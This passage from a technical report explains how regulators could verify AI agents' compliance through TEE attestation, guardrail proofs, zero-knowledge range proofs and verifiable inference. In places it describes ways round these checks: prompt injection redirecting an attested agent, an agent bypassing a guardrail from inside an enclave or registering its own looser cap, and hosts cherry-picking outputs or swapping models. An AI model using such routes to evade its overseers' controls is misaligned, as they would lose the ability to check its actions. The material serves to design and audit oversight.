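Reviewers also miss problems. In November 2026 Phala, a provider that runs models in TEEs, disclosed an incident in which an attacker could read customers' requests even though the hardware worked as designed. In a simpler example from Kang, an approved program returns the right answer but also writes the prompt to a log outside the TEE.

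Kang proposes proving mathematically that the attested software can't do such things. His group's system Bastion covers llama2.c, a very small program for running Llama 2 models. It proves that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can write its output only to one private channel. A second system, Verity, covers a model with 0.6 billion parameters and proves, among other things, that a reply depends only on the current request and the approved model. Neither system comes close to covering the software that serves a commercial model, but both offer much stronger evidence than a contract does that data isn't retained.

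### Settings outside the measurement

Even well-reviewed code can misbehave if it reads data that the chip didn't hash. If the brokerage's agent reads its "cap check" setting from an unmeasured file, the regulator sees the same measurement whether the check is on or off.

The WhatsApp audit found exactly this kind of gap. It took twelve weeks and, according to Trail of Bits, identified 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains the most instructive ones:

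- *Environment variables.* The system loaded these settings after the chip had computed the measurement. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra piece of code when a program starts. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to add code that copied every message to another server, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now restricts the characters that variables may contain and blocks dangerous ones.
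- *Hardware descriptions.* When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables listing the available devices. The measurement didn't cover these tables, so a malicious host could have invented a device with access to protected memory and read messages or keys through it. Meta wrote a new start-up program that checks the tables' signatures.
- *Firmware versions.* The system accepted the version number that the firmware reported about itself. Compromised old firmware could simply have reported a newer number. The fix compares the number with AMD's signed certificate, which the firmware can't forge.
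- *No nonce.* An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta now puts a random number from each connection into the report.

The attestation wasn't tied to Meta's own processors either. heise online's *Writing Help* explains that an attacker could therefore have impersonated the system with any compromised AMD chip of the right type. At first, the system also had no security checks on its NVIDIA GPUs.

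Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can support private AI features, and blames the problems on implementation rather than on the underlying idea. That seems fair, but the regulator would have to find any similar mistakes in the brokerage's system before relying on its attestations, and finding them in Meta's took a team of specialists three months.

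A measurement taken at start-up also can't detect later tampering, which matters more for agents than for most programs. If an attacker hijacks the agent's program after it starts, the original measurement stays the same. The attacker may not need to change the program, since a prompt injection can redirect an agent whose code is exactly what the developer wrote. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* separates evidence about the platform, the software image and the running program. It describes attestation at launch as well established and attestation during operation as still largely undefined.

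### Proof that a guardrail ran

The brokerage can partly avoid the conflict between private code and public review by publishing only the code that enforces its rules. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for guardrails, which are software that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. They describe it in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

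The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program, and everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through the wrapper. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper first. Only afterwards does the wrapper load the private agent, so the measurement m covers the guardrail but reveals nothing about the agent. For a user's input x and the agent's response r, the TEE signs a report containing m and

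d = H(x, r)

The user compiles the public wrapper to find the expected m, hashes the input and response to check d, and verifies the signature. If all three checks succeed, this response to this input came through the published guardrail.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat with people on services such as Telegram. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's software takes the measurement, so users have to trust Amazon rather than a chip manufacturer. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced the wrong measurement in all ten attempts. The checks also caught all 100 attempts to alter the report and all 100 to alter the response. These tests show that the implementation works, but they were unlikely to fail because the security of hashes and signatures was not in doubt.

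The TEE made responses and guardrail checks 25 to 38% slower. A check with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Producing a report added about 98 milliseconds, and a user could verify it in 5 milliseconds. The extra time came from encryption and from routing network traffic through the enclave. Both the agent's model and Llama Guard ran elsewhere, behind ordinary web interfaces, so these figures don't cover confidential GPUs. The test machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. That comes to about $140 a month, a very small expense for a brokerage.

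Jin and colleagues warn against advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and practise getting harmful responses past it. Because the TEE doesn't measure the private agent, an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private agent to prompts and other text that can't run as code.

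The warning applies more to the brokerage's client-data filter than to its order cap. The cap check is a few lines of exact arithmetic, so it rejects a $73,000 order under a $50,000 cap however the request is worded. Proof that the check ran on an order is good evidence that the order complied, as long as the check received the correct amount and cap. The filter has to classify text by its meaning, much as Llama Guard does, so proof that it ran is much weaker evidence that no client data got through.

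### Different proofs for different parts of an agent

An agent that rents its model from a provider can't run entirely in its own TEE. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) address this by letting each part of the agent have its own kind of proof. They treat the *host*, whoever controls the machine the agent runs on, as an adversary who may swap the model, alter inputs or invent outputs.

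At the centre of VET is an *Agent Identity Document*, which lists the agent's components and the type of proof required for each. A verifier who receives an output checks the accompanying proofs against this document. For the brokerage, it might require:

| Component | Proof | What the regulator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own code, including the cap check | TEE attestation | The chip and the reviewed code |
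| The rented model | Web Proof | The notary and the model's provider |
| Public share prices | TEE proxy | The chip and the price service |

A *Web Proof* is a notarized transcript of an encrypted web connection. In the usual design, the host and an independent notary each hold part of the connection's key, so the host can't forge the provider's reply and the notary can sign the transcript without reading it. The host can later reveal the reply while keeping its password for the service hidden. A *TEE proxy*, a simpler alternative for public data, is an attested program that fetches the data and signs what it received. Neither method requires the provider to change anything, an advantage over receipts that the provider must sign itself.

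Requests with Web Proofs usually took less than three times as long as direct ones. Grigor and colleagues also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that proves each of its portfolio decisions by combining Web Proofs with a TEE proxy, so the method can work for an agent much like the brokerage's.

VET authenticates only the outputs the host chooses to show. A host could run the agent ten times, keep the decision it likes best and present genuine proofs for that one. It could also delay or suppress an output. Grigor and colleagues say that VET doesn't prevent this. They also assume that outside services behave as specified. A Web Proof can show that a reply came from the provider's server, but the provider may have used a cheaper model than the one it advertised.

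### TRACE, a common format for the evidence

The regulator would struggle if every brokerage presented attestations in its own format. TRACE, short for Trust Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a proposed standard for packaging them. The project's page, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), includes a sample record for a payments agent. Its main parts could serve the brokerage's regulator as follows:

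| Part of the record | Contents in the sample | Use in an audit of the brokerage |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's identifier | Shows which agent the record concerns |
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | Can be compared with the documented model |
| Runtime | Type of TEE and its measurement | Identifies the software that the TEE loaded |
| Policy | Hash, version and whether the system enforces it | Shows whether version 3 of the cap policy applied |
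| Tool transcript | Hash of the tool calls and their number | Exposes changes to a transcript disclosed later |
| Build provenance | The build tool and a hash of what it produced | Helps link the software to its source code |
| Appraisal | An outside verifier's verdict | Shows who checked the attestation |
| Transparency | An address in a public log | Lets the regulator find the logged record |

A signed envelope holds all of this, along with a label for the data's sensitivity. The format builds on existing standards. Version 0.1 is a draft that supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100, and the project warns that later versions may be incompatible.

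The confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and in August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance. AMD and Intel make chips on which the evidence depends, so their involvement should help with compatibility, but it doesn't give the regulator an independent check on those chips. The Linux Foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but download counts include automated installations, so the figure doesn't show that many companies use TRACE in their audits.

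A common format doesn't make every field equally trustworthy. The sample names one of Anthropic's Claude models and gives a hash of its weights. A brokerage that rents such a model doesn't have the weights, so its TEE can't compute that hash. Unless the provider attests its own machines, the regulator has to take the provider's word for the hash.

For the tool transcript, the record contains only a hash and a count of the tool calls, so the brokerage can hand over the record without revealing any client's orders. But the regulator cannot determine from these values whether an order was below the cap. To do that, the regulator needs to see the transcript, rely on the attested cap check, or obtain a proof about the hidden amounts.

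## Zero-knowledge proofs that a rule was followed

If the brokerage publishes commitments to its order amounts, it can prove that each amount was under the cap without ever revealing the amounts.

### From a rule to a predicate

A firm's policy might say that "orders must stay within the client's limit". A proof needs a more exact statement, one that settles the currency, whether fees count, and whether a $50,000 limit allows an order for exactly $50,000. Gopalakrishna built a system, the Proof Gateway, in which every rule is a predicate with a name, a version number and a precise condition. The order cap in his example reads:

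order value in cents ≤ 1,000,000,000

Suppose a trading firm's orders are subject to a $10 million cap, and one of its agents has prepared a $7.35 million order for a retail client. A second agent, which checks risk, needs to know whether the order is within the cap, but not its value. The firm's regulator is in much the same position.

### Proving that a hidden amount is under the cap

The first agent makes a Pedersen commitment to the order value v, using a random number r:

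C = vG + rH

The second agent knows the cap, so it can work out another commitment by itself:

C′ = cap·G − C = (cap − v)G − rH

C′ is a commitment to the unused part of the cap, here $2.65 million. The order complies if this amount isn't negative. But the multiples of G repeat after q steps, where q is a huge prime, so a commitment to −1 is also a commitment to q − 1. The first agent therefore proves that v and cap − v are both between 0 and 2³² − 1 cents (about $42.9 million). A proof that a hidden number lies within stated bounds is called a *range proof*.

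A small example shows why both numbers need a range proof. Suppose q is only 1,009, the cap is 50 (in thousands of dollars), and the permitted range is 0 to 127.

| Committed amount v | cap − v | Can the agent prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 13 | Yes, both numbers are in range |
| 73 | −23, which wraps round to 986 | No, 986 is out of range |
| 1,000 | −950, which wraps round to 59 | No, 1,000 is out of range |

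If the agent had to prove only that cap − v was in range, the absurd amount in the bottom row would pass.

In Gopalakrishna's example, an order for $12.5 million fails for the same reason as the 73. The order value is in range, but cap − v is −250 million cents, which wraps round to a 76-digit number. The gateway's proving software does not create a proof for such an order, and an agent using other software would have to break the underlying cryptography to forge one.

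To show that a client's total stayed within a limit, like those in the US market-access rule, the brokerage could add up the commitments to the client's orders and give a range proof for the sum. This would work only if the sum included every order.

### How a range proof works

The prover writes the hidden number as seven binary digits, or bits, and shows that each one is a 0 or a 1. Seven bits can only make a number from 0 to 127, so this proves that the hidden number is in that range. For example, 37 is 0100101, or 32 + 4 + 1. *BLS-MT-ZKP* (2024), a paper on digital credentials, gives the test for each bit b as b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy.

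The simpler of Gopalakrishna's two programs commits to each bit b separately as bG + rH. The commitment equals rH if b is 0, and subtracting G from it leaves rH if b is 1. The prover combines two Schnorr proofs to show that it knows r in one of these cases, without revealing which. It carries out one proof honestly and forges the other by choosing the challenge first. The two challenges must add up to a number the prover can't choose, so it can forge only one proof, whereas a prover that committed to 2 instead of a bit would have to forge both.

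In the Schnorr protocol the verifier supplied the challenge. Here the prover computes it as a hash of everything it has sent so far, a method called the *Fiat–Shamir transform*. The prover can't predict the hash, so it can't prepare a false proof to fit. The finished proof is a file that the regulator can check months later without contacting the brokerage.

One proof per bit takes up a lot of space. *Bulletproofs*, a system from 2018, treat all the bits as one list and repeatedly fold it in half. Suppose a prover wants to show that 3×2 + 4×6 = 30 without sending both lists, (3, 4) and (2, 6):

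- The prover sends the two cross products, 3×6 = 18 and 4×2 = 8.
- The challenge is x = 2.
- The first list folds into 3x + 4/x = 8, and the second into 2/x + 6x = 13.
- The verifier checks that 8 × 13 equals 30 + 18x² + 8/x². Both sides come to 104.

Each list now has one number instead of two. Real Bulletproofs do this with hidden numbers, and each round adds two elements to the proof. A list of 32 bits takes five rounds, which add ten elements. With nine others, the proof has 19 elements of 32 bytes each, or 608 bytes in total. Doubling the list adds only 64 bytes. Bulletproofs also need no trusted setup, as *A Survey of Multivariate Polynomial Commitment Schemes* (2023) notes. In a trusted setup, somebody generates the system's parameters and must then destroy the secrets behind them.

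### Size and speed

Gopalakrishna measured both programs on one processor core of a rented server.

| Proof | Size | Time to create | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number, separate bit proofs | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |
| One 32-bit number, Bulletproofs | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| One 64-bit number, Bulletproofs | 672 bytes | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |
| Sixteen 64-bit numbers, one combined Bulletproof | 928 bytes | about 173 ms | 13.7 ms |

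The 608-byte proof covers one number, but the cap check needs two, v and cap − v. A combined proof would cover 64 bits in total, so it should be 672 bytes and take about as long as the 64-bit proof in the table. If the brokerage's agent placed 100,000 orders in a quarter, the proofs would take up about 67 megabytes. One core could create them in 20 minutes and the regulator could check them in three, so it would be practical to prove every order instead of a sample.

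Combining proofs saves more space. Sixteen separate 64-bit proofs total 10,752 bytes and take 28.5 milliseconds to check, while the combined proof is 928 bytes and takes 13.7 milliseconds. But a combined proof exists only if every order in it complies. If a brokerage couldn't produce one for a batch, it would need separate proofs to show which orders were under the cap.

### Tying a proof to one order

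A proof that some hidden amount is under the cap would be useless if the agent could attach it to any order. It could prove a $37,000 order once and send the same proof with a $73,000 one. The Proof Gateway prevents this as follows:

1. The gateway issues a fresh nonce for the check, along with the order number, the predicate and its version, the names of both agents and the time.
2. A program next to the firm's data reads the order value and commits to it.
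3. The program creates the range proof and includes all the details from the gateway in the hash that produces the challenge.
4. The gateway looks up the cap, derives C′ and checks the proof.
5. If the proof is valid, the order may go ahead. The gateway logs the commitment, a hash of the proof and the result, but no amount.

The proof fails with a different order number because the hash produces a different challenge. The gateway must also refuse any order without a proof, and the agent must have no other route to the exchange.

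Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, show more generally that such a proof has to cover the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy, because leaving out any of them permits a different kind of reuse. If the proof doesn't cover the agent's identity, for example, one agent can use another's proof. They also point out that checking a proof mathematically can't reveal whether it has been presented before, so the gateway has to record which nonces it has already accepted.

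Their own prototype took 352 milliseconds to create a proof and 309 milliseconds to check it, though both figures include the program's startup time. The prototype covers the agent and the planned actions, but not yet the circumstances or an explicit policy version.

### Who defines the predicate

An agent that could write its own predicates could evade a rule without forging anything. To place the $12.5 million order, it could register a cap of 2³¹ cents, about $21.5 million, and then produce a valid proof that the order complied. In the Proof Gateway, only governance staff, the people responsible for the firm's rules, can publish a predicate. They sign each one, and the gateway checks the signature at publication and at every use.

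That protects the firm from its agent. The regulator can't rely on it in the same way, because the governance staff work for the firm. The regulator has to read the predicate and compare it with the policy the firm was supposed to follow. Predicates are short, and the cap isn't secret from the regulator, so this check is far easier than reviewing the agent's code.

The regulator should look for mistakes as well as dishonesty. As Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress, a wrongly encoded policy still yields valid proofs. If the predicate expects cents and the order system supplies dollars, the $12.5 million order enters the proof as 12.5 million cents and passes, even though it exceeds the limit of one billion cents ($10 million).

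Gopalakrishna ran eleven experiments on the gateway, nearly all of them attacks, and it responded correctly each time. It rejected proofs with a single altered bit, proofs reused under another nonce or policy version, and predicates signed with the wrong key. Editing an old log entry broke the log's hash chain. None of 2,000 random attempts to prove that 2 is a bit succeeded. Gopalakrishna calls this last test a check on the implementation, since the security of range proofs rests on published mathematical arguments and random guessing would never have broken that security.

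### The amount in the proof and the amount in the books

A range proof doesn't establish where the committed amount came from. Gopalakrishna regards this lack of source integrity, not the overhead of proofs, as the main limitation of enforcing agents' policies with cryptography. He offers two arrangements. In the better one, the proving program runs beside the firm's database, so the agent never handles the amount, and the database system signs the commitment. In the weaker one, the agent creates the proof from an amount that the database system has signed.

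Both arrangements assume that the firm is honest and that somebody may have hijacked its agent. The regulator also has to consider that the firm may be dishonest. The brokerage runs the gateway and the database, and it holds the key that signs the commitments. If it wants to hide a $73,000 order, it can enter $37,000 in the database and still obtain a valid signature and proof.

A proof made before the order is sent also can't guarantee what the agent does next. The brokerage could prove that a $37,000 order complies and then send one for $73,000. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández conclude that ruling this out takes separate evidence produced at execution, such as attestation or a receipt.

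*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that better mathematics alone can't solve the general problem. It proves that no method can verify in zero knowledge all claims whose truth depends on an outside source, such as a laboratory test or a person's judgment, that the verifier can consult only by asking it questions. This holds even if the verifier has far more time than the original computation took.

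Their proof uses a huge table of random bits held by the outside source. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros, and the row's label is the prover's secret. A cheating prover could pick any row, claim that it is all zeros, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest one. A verifier that never looks at that row would receive the same messages and answers from either prover, so it couldn't tell them apart. But the verifier needs the row's label to look at it, so checking the claim would reveal the secret.

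Similarly, the regulator can ask the exchange for the amount of a particular order and learn it, or not ask and be unable to rule out an invented amount.

The outside source can solve this problem by signing its answers. The prover then shows, in zero knowledge, that it holds validly signed answers that support the claim. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every claim of the kind they consider, given standard cryptographic assumptions. The verifier has to trust the source to sign only true answers and to keep its key safe.

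A simple version works for the order cap. The brokerage sends the exchange the random number r along with the order. The exchange already sees the amount v, so it computes C = vG + rH and signs C after carrying out the order. The regulator checks the exchange's signature and an ordinary range proof. This deals with both the false database entry and the switched order, because the exchange signs a commitment to the amount it traded. But as with other receipts, the exchange has to agree to take part.

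### Binding a proof to an attestation

If the exchange won't sign, the brokerage can at least show which program read the amount by running the proving program in a TEE. Presenting an attestation next to a proof isn't enough, because the brokerage could run the approved program on a genuine order, keep the attestation, and pair it with a proof generated on another machine about an invented amount.

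Gopalakrishna therefore binds the two together in both directions. The program in the TEE reads the order value and computes the commitment C. It then asks the chip for an attestation that contains

SHA-384(C ‖ predicate ‖ version ‖ nonce ‖ order number)

so nobody can present this attestation with a different commitment. Next, the program includes a hash of the attestation in the calculation of the range proof's challenge, so nobody can present the proof with a different attestation. The same nonce must serve for both. Otherwise an attacker could combine a fresh attestation with an old proof. Governance staff also sign the measurement of the approved program, just as they sign the cap.

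Gopalakrishna tested this with a mock attestation authority, a program that imitates the chip. Anyone can work out the program's signing key, so the tests provide no evidence of security against a dishonest operator. They do show that the parts work together and that the gateway rejects a mismatched attestation or proof. They also exposed a design mistake in an early version, which always created attested proofs even though the gateway expected ordinary ones unless somebody had registered a measurement. Without a registered measurement, every proof failed.

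Real hardware would add overhead that Gopalakrishna hasn't measured. An attestation is several kilobytes, many times the size of the proof, and every new build of the program needs its own registered measurement. The data also needs protection on its way into the TEE. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, have no network connection of their own and receive everything through a host computer that the brokerage controls. The program must therefore open an encrypted connection to the database from inside the enclave. The measured software must include the information used to recognise the database, or the host could connect the program to a fake one.

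This proves that the approved program read the amount from the brokerage's real database. If the brokerage had already entered a false amount there, the program would still commit to it. The construction would be more useful to the regulator if the program fetched the amount from the exchange.

Work on this problem is at an early stage. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), announced in November 2026 with £2.4 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, plans to combine attestations that tie data to their sources with proofs that keep the data secret. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a supplier whose agent makes claims about its finances and carbon footprint to a manufacturer it has never dealt with.

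### Proofs about messages instead of amounts

*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) describes zk-MCP, a system that lets an auditor check facts about an agent's messages without reading them. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The agents exchange messages as usual and keep copies. After the session, an agent creates a proof and sends it to an outside audit service, along with a hash of each message and the number of messages of each type. The proof shows that every message has the right format and that the counts match the hashed messages.

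The agent creates the proof after the session, so this doesn't delay its messages. Jing and Qi report an overhead below 4.14% for sessions of eight messages. zk-MCP provides narrower privacy than the Proof Gateway. It hides the full messages from the auditor but not from the agents, whereas in the Proof Gateway the second agent never receives the amount.

The result would be of little use to the brokerage's regulator, which might learn that the agent made six tool calls and received two notifications, but not whether any order was under the cap. Jing and Qi also describe proofs of how much text an agent processed, for billing, and of whether its output is authentic. But their system actually proves only the format, types and hashes of messages of up to 64 bytes, which is shorter than many real orders. The agent also supplies the messages to be proved, so it could leave some out or invent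 others. The hashes contain no random number, so an auditor who guesses a short message can confirm the guess.

Unlike Bulletproofs, zk-MCP needs a trusted setup to generate the parameters for its proofs. A faulty setup can let people prove false statements. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of flaws in such proof systems, the setup for Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides payments, produced unnecessary values. An attacker who had one valid proof could have used these values to create proofs of false statements, and so counterfeit coins. A regulator that accepted proofs of this type would have to examine both the proofs and how the parameters were generated.

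### Auditing machine-learning software

A bank that uses a model to score borrowers may have to show that each score came from the model its auditor approved. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes ZKMLOps, a system for such audits. The bank publishes the Merkle root of a set of approved inputs and a hash of the model and its settings. For each audited score, the bank proves that the hashed model computed it from one of the approved inputs. The auditor sees neither the model nor the borrower's data.

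Such a proof covers only the bundle, so the bank could be using a different model for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap, and give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* similarly notes that proving some code is safe doesn't show that the agent someone is dealing with runs that code. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest attesting the live service, or keeping a hash chain of every input and output it handles. They conclude that proofs replace trust in the bank's honesty with trust in the cryptography and in the link between the proof and the audited software.

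Proofs about a model's computation take far longer to create than range proofs. For a small credit model with 7,800 parameters, creating a proof took about 0.74 seconds, roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model. The TEE systems that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite took at most about twice as long as ordinary computation. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend proofs for occasional audits, where an auditor wants evidence that it can check months later without trusting a chip. For a constant stream of decisions, they prefer proofs for a random sample, and they recommend TEEs where the auditor is willing to trust the hardware. A brokerage could reasonably create a range proof for every order and prove the model's computation only when the regulator questions a particular decision.

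### Rules that don't reduce to arithmetic

Gopalakrishna's predicates can check that a number is within limits or that a value is on a list, and can combine such checks with "and" and "or". They can't decide whether a message is appropriate, and there is no formula like cap − v for testing whether advice was suitable for a client. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar difficulty with permissions that one agent passes to another, because their scope often depends on meaning rather than numbers. What can be proved about such permissions, and how much computation the proofs would take, is still an open question.

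The brokerage can sometimes replace a vague rule with a stricter, exact one. For example, it could prove that every recorded message went to an address on an approved list, even though it can't prove that no message contained client data. This check would detect a message sent to a newspaper, but not a client's name in a message to an approved supplier of share prices.

It could also ask someone to make the judgment and sign it. In an example from Chiesa and colleagues, a physician reviews an employee's medical records and signs answers about them. The employer receives a proof that the signed answers support the conclusion "fit to work at heights", but never sees the records. A compliance officer could review the brokerage's advice in the same way, though the regulator would have to trust the officer's judgment. An AI auditor in a TEE, as in Rowstron's system, could take the officer's place.

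### What the proofs give away

A range proof hides the amount, but anyone who watches the gateway can see which predicate an agent used, when, and how often. Gopalakrishna's example is a burst of order-cap checks, which reveals that somebody is trading. If a client's agent requests forty checks in the minute after a company reports its profits, an observer can guess what the client is doing.

If the brokerage normally proves that each order is within the cap, the regulator can infer from a missing proof that the order was probably above it. It is legitimate for the regulator to learn this, but a competitor with access to the same log would learn it too.

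The brokerage could hide the pattern by submitting proofs in one batch at the end of each day and padding each batch to the same size with zero-dollar dummy orders. Gopalakrishna mentions batching and padding but didn't test them. A proof submitted in the evening can't stop an order that the agent sent that morning, so a brokerage that wants to block excessive orders still has to run the cap check before each order.

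## Checking that the stated model produced the recorded output

A range proof shows that an order was under the cap, whichever model proposed it. The regulator may also want to know which model that was, because the brokerage tested and documented one particular model, and the test results don't apply to a cheaper or altered one.

If the brokerage rents its model, it can't tell either. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a customer can't tell from a reply's text which model wrote it, whether the provider compressed the weights more than advertised, whether it cut the answer short, or whether it made its random choices as promised. Outside tests that compare a service's replies with reference samples miss model swaps when the provider makes them in 20% of requests or fewer, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

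With *verifiable inference*, the provider supplies evidence that a particular model produced a particular reply. This evidence can be an attestation from a confidential GPU, if the auditor trusts the chip, or a cryptographic proof, which doesn't require that trust.

### The claim to prove

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then either takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random, with higher scores more likely to win. Solberg writes the claim as

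y = F(W, x, r)

Here F is the exact procedure for computing the reply y from the model's weights W, the prompt x and the random seed r, which determines the random draws. The provider must not choose r, because it could then try different seeds until it got a reply it liked.

The provider publishes a commitment to the weights W beforehand. Anyone can download an open model and check that the commitment in *Sable* matches it. With a closed model, the commitment shows only that the provider used the same weights each time, so someone still has to link those weights to the documented model. An outside evaluator could do this by demanding proofs during its own tests. Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) gave this use much attention because it would let an auditor tell whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated.

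Anyone checking the claim needs x and y as well as the proof. The brokerage already has both, so it can check its provider's replies without exposing anything new. The regulator would have to read the prompt, which may contain a client's holdings, so it should repeat the check only for replies it has a reason to see.

### Why ordinary inference resists an exact proof

Models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The order of additions therefore affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

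A GPU adds up thousands of numbers in an order that depends on its software and on how many requests it is processing at once, so the same model and prompt can produce slightly different scores from one run to the next. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later token may change too.

A cryptographic proof needs exact relations between whole numbers. Solberg therefore defines an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and fixes every rounding rule in advance. The provider has to serve this version to its customers, because the proof doesn't cover the original model.

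The two versions differ noticeably, choosing the same next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection under greedy decoding. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and within 1.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems. A brokerage relying on these proofs should run its own tests on the integer version.

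### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of weights by a list of numbers from the previous layer, called activations, and adding up the products. Suppose the weights are (2, 5), the activations are (3, 4), and the prover claims that the total is 26. A *sum-check* tests this as follows:

- Each list becomes a straight line that passes through its two entries at t = 0 and t = 1. The weights give w(t) = 2 + 3t, and the activations give a(t) = 3 + t.
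- The prover sends the product of the lines, g(t) = 6 + 11t + 3t².
- The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
- The verifier picks a random t, say 4, and works out g(4) = 98.
- It compares this with w(4) × a(4) = 14 × 7, which is also 98.

A prover who claims a total of 27 has to send a different formula, such as 6 + 12t + 3t². At t = 4 this gives 102, so the last check fails. Two different quadratic formulas can agree at no more than two values of t, and Sable picks t from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

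With two entries, the verifier could just as easily do the multiplication itself. For longer lists, the protocol runs in rounds that each halve the list, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only one value computed from the weights and one from the activations. The prover opens the weights' value from the published commitment. The activations' value becomes a new claim about the layer below, so the proof starts at the reply and works back to the prompt. As with range proofs, a hash can supply the random choices.

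The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p of about 2.1 billion, which are small enough for a GPU to process quickly but can wrap round, as the order amounts did in the range-proof example. Sable therefore also proves bounds on the numbers, so that a relation can't hold among the remainders while failing for the actual values.

### Looking up the steps that aren't multiplication

Between multiplications, a model applies functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to express as sums and products. The integer version replaces each function with a table that lists an output for every permitted input. The prover must show that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

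Suppose the table contains 2, 5 and 7, each number standing for one input-output pair, and the computation used 2, 5 and 2. The prover commits to how often it used each entry: twice, once and never. If the list is honest, then for any X

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 2) = 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5) + 0/(X − 7)

The verifier tests this at a random X. At X = 10, both sides are 0.45. If the prover had replaced 5 with 6, which isn't in the table, the left side would be 0.5. The prover has to fix its counts before it learns X, so it can't adjust them to make the two sides match.

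Wrapping round also weakens this test. If a prover used the same false entry exactly p times, the extra terms would add up to a multiple of p, which counts as zero, and the test would miss the false entry. A text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so Sable splits them into groups of about a billion and tests each group separately.

### How far the cost has fallen

In 2024 zkLLM, the first of these systems to handle models with billions of parameters, took 803 seconds on one GPU to produce a proof for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Researchers reasonably concluded that such proofs were too slow to use. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that full proofs "still appear to be infeasible". Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) took a similar view in February in *Privacy-Preserving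 Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*.

By November, two systems had made that judgement outdated. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, can produce proofs for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

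Below, the figures for Sable come from Solberg, and most of those for FlashProve come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Time to prove, on one GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times as long | 72 to 94 times the GPU time |
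| Size of a proof | 141 MB | 19 MB |
| Time to check | 19 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

FlashProve can handle such a large model partly because Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, which uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the prover's work depends on this smaller number. The prover also loads the weights in pieces, so one GPU is enough, and it handles requests in batches after the replies have been sent. A request handled alone takes almost a minute.

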